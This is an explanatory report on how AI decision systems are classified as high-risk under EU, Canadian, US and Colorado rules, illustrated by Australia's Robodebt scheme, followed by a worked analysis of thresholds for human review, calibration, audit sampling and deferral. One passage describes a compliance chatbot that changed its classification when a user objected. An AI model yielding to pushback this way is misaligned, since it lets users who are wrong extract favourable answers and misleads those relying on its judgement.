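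OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in fifteen categories of use. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreigners seeking entry, hiring federal staff, and deciding on benefits or detecting benefit fraud. A relief fund run by a US agency would fall into the benefits category. Unlike the EU's list, this one is open, so an agency must also apply the general definition to uses not on it.

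The memo does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people. IRCC's work-permit tool is such a system, because IRCC staff wrote all its rules. Canada required a published assessment of the tool, but a US agency could run the same tool without asking whether it was high-impact.

For a high-impact use, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide "suitable" human oversight and, when appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memo does not require a person to make the final decision, whereas the Canadian directive did for Levels III and IV. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the AI.

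An agency can avoid some or all of these duties in several ways. An official can determine in writing that a use in one of the presumed categories does not meet the definition. The official must notify the agency's chief AI officer, who has to show the determination to OMB only on request.

The chief AI officer can also waive individual duties for a system that remains high-impact. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that the duty would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and cannot delegate the decision. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report each waiver within 30 days and publish a summary. Agencies must include waivers for secret uses in their published count.

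Small, temporary pilots are exempt too, if the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must let people opt in or out where possible and follow the required practices where practicable. Canada's directive has no such exemption and applies once a pilot's output contributes to decisions about real people.

### What agencies declared

In the 2025 edition of their annual AI inventory, 41 federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses and labelled 445 of them high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026) reports that they declared another 110 uses not high-impact although OMB's list presumes they are. Some of the 445 may fall outside the presumed categories, so the presumption covered at most 555 uses, and agencies rejected it for at least about a fifth of them.

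That alone does not show abuse, since a presumption is meant to be rebuttable. The agencies' reasons are more worrying. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition she considers "extremely narrow".

The wording leaves room for this argument, because nearly any agency that keeps an official in the process can say that the official's judgement is the principal basis. OMB says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but it offers no way to measure how much an official relies on the output. If officials at a relief fund reject 98% of the applications that the system advises them to reject, the agency can still describe the output as advice and not label the use high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy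 in the Biden White House, suggested to FedScoop that agencies could instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover far more systems, including some that barely matter, but agencies could apply it without guessing how much weight an official gives the output.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI set a standard between these two. In its original text, the law covered systems that made a "consequential decision" or were a *substantial factor* in making one. A consequential decision was one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to services such as education, employment, lending, housing, healthcare or insurance, or on their cost or terms. An output could be a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was able to alter the outcome. Under that wording, an official's signature alone would not have taken a system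 outside the law. The law was aimed at private companies, whereas OMB's memo binds only federal agencies.

The federal wording led agencies to remove labels from some AI uses. Under President Biden, agencies had to flag AI that affected rights or safety if it controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained a label, including some in medical diagnosis and billing.

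The overall share of flagged uses also fell, from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, but NASA's figures exaggerate the drop. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, mostly because it began to include research projects, and labelled only one of them high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14%.

Agencies also seem to apply the test very differently. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent recount of OMB's data, shows that the Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services labelled 2 of 447, although Brookings counts 89 health and medical uses in its inventory. Differences in the departments' work, such as veterans' hospitals treating patients directly, seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. FedScoop also reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline and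 that some removed high-impact labels. An agency that removes a label no longer has to meet the duties that came with it.

Even where the label remains, the public can't always tell whether anyone is overseeing the system. The recount found an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses, but this overstates the problem because OMB requires such details only for fully deployed uses. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk-management information. An agency may have an appeal process that it didn't report, but that is little help to someone who has lost a benefit and wants to know whom to ask.

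## Why the same task is classified differently

Suppose a patient needs an operation that costs the equivalent of €30,000 and cannot pay for it alone. An AI system reads the medical file and advises a claims officer to refuse funding. How the law classifies the system depends largely on who employs the officer, even though a wrong refusal does the same harm whoever the employer is.

### One medical claim, five answers

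| Who decides the claim | Status of the AI system | What determines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private health insurer in the EU | Not high-risk | Annex III covers the pricing of health insurance, not claims |
| Public benefits office in the EU | High-risk | Annex III covers eligibility for public benefits, including healthcare |
| Canadian federal programme | Level I to IV | The department's answers to a questionnaire |
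| US federal agency | Presumed high-impact | Whether the output is a principal basis for the decision |
| Private US health insurer | No general federal label | The federal memo binds only agencies |

Canadian departments and US agencies have some control over how their own tasks are classified. Neither government's test applies to private US insurers, though some states regulate how insurers refuse to cover care.

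The gap is widest inside the EU, where the same Act can classify the same task in opposite ways. *Essential Services*, an online list of examples from the European Commission, classifies as high-risk a system that assesses applications for healthcare to determine whether an outside body should examine them in depth, even if a case handler decides whether to forward the file. But a private insurer's system that recommends refusing a whole claim can stay off the list.

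Public benefits are on the Act's high-risk list because people who apply for them typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*. Most of this is equally true of a patient whose insurer refuses to pay. But the recital is part of the Act's preamble, which can only explain the list, and the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that the broad idea of an essential service does not by itself make a system high-risk.

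Whether fraud detection counts as high-risk also depends on such wording. In credit scoring, a system is exempt if its main purpose is to detect financial fraud. Health and life insurance have no such exemption, so a pricing system that also looks for fraud remains high-risk. In public benefits, flagging suspicious applications is a high-risk use. A program that spots forged payslips could therefore be exempt at a bank and high-risk at a benefits office, although a false alarm at either could delay money the applicant urgently needs.

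### System, use or single decision

The rules disagree partly because they apply to different things. If the benefits office's system runs on a general-purpose language model, the AI Act applies the high-risk label to the system and has separate rules for the model. US agencies label each use of AI. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision that a machine alone has made about a person.

The same software can also be classified differently depending on where it is used or what data it uses. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German AI startups, gives the example of software that predicts when machines need maintenance. It may be low-risk in an ordinary factory but high-risk on wind turbines, which can count as critical infrastructure. Software that plans shifts may be low-risk if it works from expected customer numbers and high-risk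 if it uses the characteristics of individual employees.

It can be hard to say where a system ends. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), an earlier study by the German initiative appliedAI, pointed out that maintenance software is often not part of the machine it monitors, so it is unclear whether the software can be a safety component of that machine.

Online compliance checkers may give companies little help with this. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve such tools and collected reports from the eight that work by questionnaire. All eight gave a risk level, but only two stated what kind of thing they had assessed, such as an AI system or a model.

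### Severity, likelihood and influence

People who agree on what they are labelling may still weigh the harm differently. One system might wrongly refuse one claim in 10,000 for a €30,000 operation, and another might wrongly refuse one claim in fifty for €150 glasses. The average loss is €3 per claim in both cases. Someone who looks at the worst outcome will label only the first system high-risk. Someone who goes by the average will treat the two alike, and someone who counts only errors will rate the second as worse.

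The AI Act emphasises the severity of potential harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's approach as based on an abstract risk assessment, meaning that lawmakers judged whole kinds of use in advance. This is practical because a provider must classify its system before launch, when nobody has a reliable error rate from real use. The drawback is that a carefully tested benefits system gets the same label as a carelessly tested one.

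The likelihood of harm is harder to leave out of the classification when a product has a backup. In its 2023 study, appliedAI asked whether an AI system with a safety-critical function is still a safety component if other equipment would take over and prevent harm. A backup makes an accident less likely but no less severe, so the answer depends on whether the person classifying the system is thinking of likelihood or severity.

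The rules also differ on how much an output must influence a decision before they apply. The system that picks healthcare applications for closer examination is high-risk in the EU because it can materially influence who gets treatment. If a competent officer properly reviews its output, the decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and a US agency running the same system could deny that the output was the principal basis for the decision.

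Material influence is the broadest of these tests, but it is difficult to judge from a product description. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) lists signs of it, such as producing a separate output for each person and contributing to the substance of the decision. The law firm adds that even a "support" tool may shape outcomes if a company uses it at scale or to filter people early in the process.

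One of the European Commission's examples shows how much a tool's classification can depend on the customer. The Commission exempts a tool that transcribes a benefits interview and summarises it for the decision, as long as the case handler attends the interview and can check the summary. If an office later has one employee conduct interviews and another decide the cases, the second employee cannot check the summary against their own memory of the interview. The reason for the exemption then largely no longer applies, even though the provider has changed nothing.

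### How often classifiers agree

In its 2023 study, appliedAI classified 106 AI systems for ordinary business functions under the drafts of the Act that existed at the time:

| Result | Systems | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. The European Commission had estimated 5% to 15% in 2021. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, while seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. The Commission has since answered one of the open legal questions in its draft guidelines, about companies that have to look for money laundering, so some of the 40% of cases that were unclear came from questions that guidance could settle.

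The 2026 startup study used the Act's final text but predated those guidelines. It covered 628 startups and could not classify 69 of them, mostly because their websites left out relevant details. Of the other 559, it rated 142 (25.4%) as high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI startups.

However, the two figures measure different things. The Commission estimated a share of AI applications, while the study gave each startup the label of its riskiest product. The startups had 2,451 uses of AI between them, or nearly four each. If a startup has four uses and each has an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, the chance that at least one is high-risk is about 25%. A startup's products tend to be similar, so the true share of uses is probably above 7%, but it could be within the Commission's range. The study also did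 not apply the exemptions in the Act's filter, and doing so would lower the high-risk count.

Five language models produced the initial labels by majority vote, and two human reviewers then checked them. The vote matched the final label for 501 of the 559 startups (89.6%), which the study reports as the tool's accuracy. But the reviewers saw the machine's label before choosing their own, which exposed them to automation bias, so the figure measures how often they kept that label. In 49 of the 58 disagreements, they changed a startup from high-risk to low-risk. They never changed one to high-risk, perhaps because the models were cautious, or perhaps because a low-risk label gave the reviewers no reason to look more closely.

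*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) found the opposite kind of error when it compared how experts and a language model labelled 138 uses of AI. They agreed on 90% of the uses. In the remaining 14 cases, the experts said they had too little information, while the model's label was "low risk". Missing information should prompt a question to the provider, but a "low risk" label hides the need to ask.

Automated classifiers still make mistakes even when they are given a description of the case. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a classifier found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of the scenarios it labeled high-risk were correctly labeled. It had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, which the Act defines less clearly. When Tao and colleagues gave the same prompt to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o classified the case incorrectly and the newer GPT-5 classified it correctly. Models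 have improved a good deal since, so errors in reading the law should become rarer, but even a better model will lack any facts the provider didn't write down.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The paper's tool looks for 44 facts about a system before it assigns a risk level. It found six in the public documentation of a program that ranks CVs and five in that of a program that analyses medical scans. It rated both programs high-risk.

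Five AI ethics researchers each classified the programs, and all five called the hiring program high-risk. On the medical program, which also predicts body statistics from scans, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell. The team had chosen this program because its classification was contestable, so the split is weak evidence of how often experts disagree in general. It does show that people who all agree on a familiar case can differ by a whole risk level on an unusual one.

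Most companies will rely on their own staff, not researchers, to classify their AI systems. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) observed 11 employees of a large company as they classified their own systems with an online questionnaire, then had another 67 do it alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether EU product law required an outside assessment, a question that can involve any of about twenty laws. In the observed sessions, several people considered how their system might be misused when they should have considered its intended use, which often led to a wrong classification. The study did not measure how many people answered correctly, so some of the 46 who reported no difficulty may have been wrong without realizing it.

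### The incentive to classify low

Researchers who supported the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on first-year compliance for one high-risk product. The German startups had raised a median of less than €2.5 million in every risk class, so compliance could take roughly a tenth or more of a typical startup's funding.

The high-risk label may also put off customers. Vendors told appliedAI in 2023 that companies were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk. Yet appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk category when in doubt, to avoid legal trouble later. Both seem plausible, and a company's choice probably depends on whether it thinks anyone will check. The US agencies that dropped their high-impact labels faced few outside checks and had more to gain from a low label than from a cautious one.

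A company can also push the tool it uses to change a classification. Tao and colleagues describe a chatbot that wrongly called a system prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The user was right, but a chatbot that changes its answer when users object may also do so for a provider who is wrong and would save €200,000 from the change.

### Robodebt and harm in total

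Most classifications start from the harm one wrong decision does to one person. This can miss a moderate error that a system repeats hundreds of thousands of times, as happened with Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme. Robodebt relied on a simple calculation that officials had chosen, not on machine learning.

The Department of Human Services proposed the Robodebt scheme, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015. According to the royal commission that later investigated it, the aim was to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010–11. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The scheme often divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

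Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits without reporting it. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the calculation produces a debt of A$6,500 that the person does not owe.

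This error could affect anyone with uneven earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the inquiry, explains on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. People without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings, especially students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

Officials used to investigate such mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for pay records before raising a debt. Robodebt removed most of this checking. Recipients now had to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier, and if they did not, the system could use the average.

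From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The average was at most about A$4,300 per person. A reviewer looking at one such debt might well have rated the stakes as moderate, and a rule that sent only debts above A$5,000 to a person would have let the average debt through without review. But a faulty calculation produces the same error wherever the system applies it, while an official who misunderstands the income rules affects only their own files.

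The harm went beyond money. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It also notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases while the scheme continued. Each ruling could help the person who had appealed, but the department kept using the method on everyone else.

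The Robodebt royal commission published its report in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its central finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the preface, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and was struck by how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was lawful (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The commission also criticised outside watchdogs, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

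Much of today's AI regulation would probably not cover the calculation, which divides a year's income by 26. The EU lists systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits as high-risk, but this calculation would probably not count as AI, and the US memo also excludes such fixed rules. Canada's directive and the GDPR can cover them. Anyone classifying tasks by harm should therefore not start with how sophisticated the software is.

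### Questions to ask of any task

A provider or agency has to follow the legal wording that applies to it. An organisation that also wants to know which of its tasks are dangerous can ask five questions, none of which mentions the type of institution or software:

1. Who is harmed? This includes people whom the system delays or flags for extra scrutiny, as well as those it refuses. People who depend on the outcome and cannot go elsewhere have the most to lose.
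2. How badly? The answer should describe the worst error that could realistically happen, including damage to health and severe distress. An average can hide the one refused operation among thousands of refused pairs of glasses.
3. How reversibly? An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim six months later, but the patient's illness may have become untreatable by then.
4. How many? If the system has a fault, the number that matters is everyone who meets that fault before somebody notices and stops it.
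5. Can they contest it? They need to know about the decision, understand the reasons and get an answer in time. Someone also has to check whether a successful appeal leads to a correction for other people in the same position.

For the €30,000 operation, the answers to the first three questions are the same for all five institutions. The number of patients and their rights of appeal may differ, but a wrong refusal could do lasting harm at any of them, so all five should classify the task as high-risk.

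A better rule is to treat a task as high-risk if a single error could do serious and lasting harm, or if a moderate error could reach many people who would struggle to contest it. Adding the answers up as points would let a good answer to one question cancel out a terrible answer to another. Robodebt meets the second condition even if only the money is considered. Storm claims are a closer case. An insurer that handles a few hundred a year and answers complaints quickly could reasonably leave them out of the high-risk category, but one that runs the same system on 100,000 claims should include them unless it can show that it would notice a repeated error early.

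## How to calculate a threshold for human review

An insurer that treats storm claims as high-risk still has to decide which of its 100,000 claims a handler will review. It can set the threshold at a round number such as €5,000, or calculate the point at which a handler's time prevents more loss than it costs. The calculation is short, but finding good numbers for it is much harder.

### Chow's rule for declining to answer

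The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1970, for pattern-recognition machines that could decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a fixed penalty, d. If an answer has a probability s of being right, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 − s, so the machine should answer only when 1 − s is smaller than d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example d = 0.2, where the machine answers whenever the probability of being right is above 80%. It answers at both 88% and 96%, so its probability estimates need to be accurate mainly around the cut-off.

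Chow's rule does not model a person taking over when the machine leaves a case undecided. In claims handling, a reviewer takes over, and that reviewer costs money and makes mistakes. A wrong decision on a $20,000 claim also usually does more harm than one on a $200 claim.

### The claim value at which review pays

Suppose a US insurer runs the same kind of storm-claim system, so that the amounts are in dollars. The calculation needs six quantities:

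- p is the share of claims the system gets wrong when nobody checks.
- q is the share still wrong after review, including errors that reviewers add.
- c is the cost of one review.
- v is the value of the claim.
- k is the fraction of that value lost through an error.
- f is any harm from an error that does not depend on the claim's value, such as distress or the hours a homeowner spends on a complaint.

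An error therefore costs k·v + f. Without review, the expected loss on a claim is p(k·v + f). With review, it is c + q(k·v + f). Review pays when it lowers the total, which happens when

(p − q)(k·v + f) > c

The examples below assume that k is 1 (an error costs the full value of the claim), a review costs $25, and the system gets 4% of claims wrong.

| Situation | q | f | Review pays above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
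| Good reviewers, no fixed harm | 1% | $0 | $833 |
| Good reviewers, fixed harm | 1% | $500 | $333 |
| Reviewers who mostly defer to the machine | 3% | $0 | $2,500 |
| Reviewers who remove no errors overall | 4% or more | Any | No value |

With good reviewers, 100 reviews cost $2,500 and remove three errors, so the insurer pays $833 per error removed. If each error also causes a fixed $500 of harm, the cut-off falls by $500, because removing an error saves that amount on top of the claim's value.

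When reviewers mostly defer to the machine, as they did in several experiments on automation bias, 100 reviews remove only one error. Under the formula, fewer claims then qualify for review, but the insurer would usually do better to improve the reviews. On a $2,000 claim, a $25 review saves $20 if the error rate after review (q) is 3%, and $60 if q is 1%.

If q is equal to or higher than p, accuracy does not justify review, however large the claim. The homeowner may still deserve a person who can explain a refusal, whatever the values of p and q.

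The result also depends on whose losses the insurer counts. A wrongful payment costs the insurer money, while a wrongful refusal saves it money at the homeowner's expense. An insurer that counted only its own losses would have little reason to review refusals, apart from the cost of complaints and lawsuits. The formula protects homeowners only if k and f include their losses.

A 4% error rate may also be optimistic. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on 3,780 car, property and health claims, which one of the six had generated from real claim materials and insurance rules. The models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases. Four claims experts, who judged a sample without seeing the answers, were right in 96.8%. If an insurer used the best of these models and its reviewers matched the experts, p would be about 20% and q about 3%, and a $25 review would be worth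 its cost on any claim above roughly $150. An independent assessment probably costs more than $25, but even at $100 the cut-off would be about $600.

The benchmark also shows why an insurer may need a different value of p for each type of claim. One model, Kimi-K2.6, was right on 87% of car claims and 70% of medical claims. Using its average accuracy for both would send too many car claims to handlers and too few medical ones.

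### From claim value to confidence score

An average error rate ignores what the system reports about each claim. If its scores are calibrated, a claim scored s has a 1 − s chance of being wrong, and this can replace p in the formula. For a claim of a given value, a handler should see it when

s < 1 − q − c/(k·v + f)

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives the same condition for systems that read invoices and bank statements. If reviewers never err (q = 0), the cut-off is 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only cut-off that minimises expected cost when scores are calibrated.

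With c at $25 and q at 1%, the cut-offs are as follows:

| Claim value | Review below this score if f = $0 | Review below this score if f = $500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 0.740 | 0.948 |
| $500 | 0.940 | 0.965 |
| $1,000 | 0.965 | 0.973 |
| $4,000 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| $10,000 | 0.988 | 0.988 |

A fixed harm matters a lot for small claims but very little for large ones. Every cut-off is below 0.99, because when the system's confidence is above 99%, it is already more accurate than a reviewer who leaves 1% of claims wrong.

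A $4,000 roof claim with a score of 0.93 is well below the cut-off for paying it automatically. A $25 review would reduce the chance of error from 7% to 1%, which saves an expected $240. Paying such claims automatically from a score of 0.90 would make sense only if a review cost at least $360.

This assumes that reviewers do equally well at every score, which is doubtful because a claim that is hard for the system may also be hard for the handler. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that review raises accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the system on the cases they receive. In the paper's experiment, the break-even reviewer accuracy was about 93%. Overall accuracy figures for handlers and systems are not enough to determine whether review will raise accuracy, because handlers receive the hard cases.

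The two kinds of error may also need different cut-offs. Yu and colleagues' system predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm migrating salmon. They assumed that a false alarm costs 3 times as much as one expert review, and a missed warm day 100 times as much. If reviewers make no mistakes, an expert should check a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a "danger" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33%. An insurer that regards wrongful refusals as worse than wrongful payments can likewise require a higher score for automatic refusal than for automatic payment.

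### When there are too few reviewers

So far, every claim for which review pays gets one. If handlers cannot keep up, the insurer has to rank the claims. Suppose four are waiting, with q at 1% and f at zero:

| Claim value | Score | Expected saving from review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $600 | 0.70 | $174 |
| $4,000 | 0.93 | $240 |
| $10,000 | 0.95 | $400 |
| $20,000 | 0.985 | $100 |

All four savings exceed $25, but a handler with time for only one claim should review the $10,000 one, even though it is neither the largest nor the least certain. Yu and colleagues prove that ranking by expected saving is optimal when the number of reviews is limited, and that each additional review saves no more than the one before. A shortage of time also raises the real cost of a review. If the handler has time for two of these claims, reviewing either one means giving up the $174 saving on the $600 claim,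 so a new claim has to save more than $174 rather than $25.

Reviews can also take different amounts of time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that dividing each review's expected benefit by the time it takes gives a workable order. Finding the exact solution requires solving a knapsack problem, which here means choosing the set of reviews with the greatest total expected benefit that fits into the available time.

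The main point of one study is that a suspicious answer may be hard to correct. The study used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed for 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by risk, severity and ease of correction both caught about 40% of the wrong answers. But only about 43 of the errors caught by ranking on risk alone could be corrected with the available evidence, compared with about 102 when all three criteria were used.

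The second ranking favoured arithmetic errors that were easy to fix over serious errors that were harder to fix. In one run, it excluded from review every answer that overstated the scope of a finding. An insurer that copied it could correct many miscalculated repair bills while leaving disputes about the age of a roof unchecked. The researchers also based the ease-of-correction ratings on their own assumptions, without involving human reviewers.

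Lonkar treats review capacity as a fixed limit alongside a maximum error rate. If no cut-off satisfies both, the system does not qualify for automatic processing, and the company may not relax the cut-off after seeing the test errors. This seems right for high-risk tasks. Otherwise a company with a backlog could let more errors through when it should hire more handlers or automate less.

### Estimating the error rates

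To check calibration, the insurer groups past proposals by score and counts how many in each group were right. Researchers often summarise the result as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. If the gap is large, the insurer can fit a curve that adjusts the raw scores to match actual accuracy more closely. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports that such a curve reduced one small model's calibration error from 0.687 to 0.030.

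However, a curve that always rises with the score leaves the order of the claims unchanged. If good and bad proposals all score 0.93, they will still share a score after the correction, and no cut-off can separate them. Calibration helps the insurer choose a cut-off, but the system must also give its errors lower scores than its correct answers. This is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. One of Shen's models answered 89% of a set of science questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.509.

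Average calibration can also hide differences between groups. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) finds that a single threshold for all languages gives more protection than intended in languages with plenty of training data and less than intended in harder ones. A separate threshold for each language meets the target in every language, but some languages then need far more human review. An insurer with Spanish-speaking customers should therefore check the scores on those customers' claims separately.

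Estimating q also requires checking the reviewers' work. Lonkar distinguishes errors that a reviewer corrects, errors that a reviewer accepts, correct outputs that a reviewer needlessly changes, and cases that remain unresolved. The needless changes are easy to overlook. Suppose the system gets 4% of claims wrong, and a handler catches half of those errors but also makes 2% of the correct decisions wrong. The handler removes 2 errors per 100 claims and adds 1.92, so q is 3.92%. At $25 a review, the cut-off rises to $31,250, even though the handler catches half of the system's errors.

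### Audits on both sides of the cut-off

No handler sees the claims that the system settles alone, so the insurer has to audit a random sample of them. If 299 randomly chosen claims contain no error, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This is because, if the rate were 1% or more, the chance of drawing 299 correct claims would be at most 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. Lonkar gives the general formula and calculates that a limit of 0.1% would require about 2,995 cases. A single error among the 299 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. To get back under 1%, the insurer would need to audit 473 claims and find no more than one error.

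The formula assumes that the claims are independent, but Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier may not be. Twenty claims from the same street after the same storm aren't independent either, because they may all contain the same mistake. The auditors should also assess each claim before they see the system's proposal, or the audit will be subject to the same automation bias as ordinary review.

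The $833 cut-off assumes an error rate without review (p) of 4%, so an audit of 299 claims below the cut-off should find about 12 errors. Finding none would be surprising. It would suggest that p is no higher than the 1% error rate assumed after review (q), so reviewing these claims would not improve accuracy. Finding 24 errors would put p at about 8% and lower the cut-off to $357.

Banks test the thresholds for their money-laundering alerts in a similar way, but they check cases on both sides. A monitoring system might raise an alert when a customer's cash deposits exceed a set amount. Analysts investigate samples from just above and just below that amount. If the cases below look as suspicious as those above, the bank has reason to lower the threshold. If alerts just above it almost never uncover suspicious activity, the bank may be able to raise it.

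The insurer could do the same at $833. The formula predicts that reviewing 300 claims just above the line will remove nine errors overall and save about $7,500, which is what the 300 reviews cost. If review removes only three, the line is probably too low, but the numbers are so small that the insurer should repeat the test before moving the line. If handlers also review 300 claims just below the line and remove 20 errors, the line is too high. Sampling below the line matters most for wrongful payments, because homeowners rarely report them.

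### How well language models know when they are wrong

Many newer systems have no built-in confidence score, so companies ask a language model to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models with 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating the true chance of being right would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. One volunteer is weak evidence of how people in general would score, but the models differ enough to matter to a company choosing one.

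In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how such differences affect the amount of review work. Sixteen AI systems audited 750 patient records, answering questions such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury after a scan, and stated their confidence in each answer. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, so the confidence scores were informative but weak. A system's accuracy barely predicted its AUROC.

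Two systems, built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. To ensure that at least 76% of final answers were right, the GPT-5.4 system had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, and the Sonnet 5 system 29.6%. Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without testing any reviewers, that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. A company that compared only the two accuracy figures would have missed that the GPT-5.4 system needed about a third more review staff.

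One study shows why a company should not test a cut-off on the cases it used to choose it. Cut-offs were chosen on half of the cases and tested on the other half. Only 46% passed the test when they were chosen to meet the target exactly, compared with 95% when the aim was five percentage points higher.

Models also often repeat the same few confidence values, which makes a threshold harder to set. *Beveridge* (2026) finds that general language models gave maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers, so a company can automate only all of those answers or none of them. In Chatrath and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

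Some companies may prefer to let the model decide when to refer a decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, telling them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or refer the decision when that accuracy was about 53%, while for GPT-5-nano the threshold was about 91%. Neither the models' size nor their design predicted these thresholds. When an error cost four times as much as a referral, a model should have acted only if the likely accuracy was above 75%. GPT-5-mini made the best choice 65% of the time in that case, and 87% of the time with more reasoning and an explicit statement of the costs.

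Training can improve both a model's choices and its confidence scores. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to calculate the expected costs step by step, and it then chose correctly in nearly every case, including on a task it had not seen in training. But its success rate fell to about 84% when it was not told the likely accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training reduced a model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 while its accuracy hardly changed. It therefore seems safer for a company to measure accuracy itself and apply the cut-off outside the model than to rely on the model's untrained judgement.

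### Learning to defer

A rule based on confidence only determines when to use a system that has already been trained. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the system and the handover rule together. They give the system one additional possible answer, "hand over to the expert". The training data include the correct answer and the expert's answer for each case. Training encourages the correct answer in every case, and also encourages the handover if the expert was right. The aim is a system that hands over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's own best answer.

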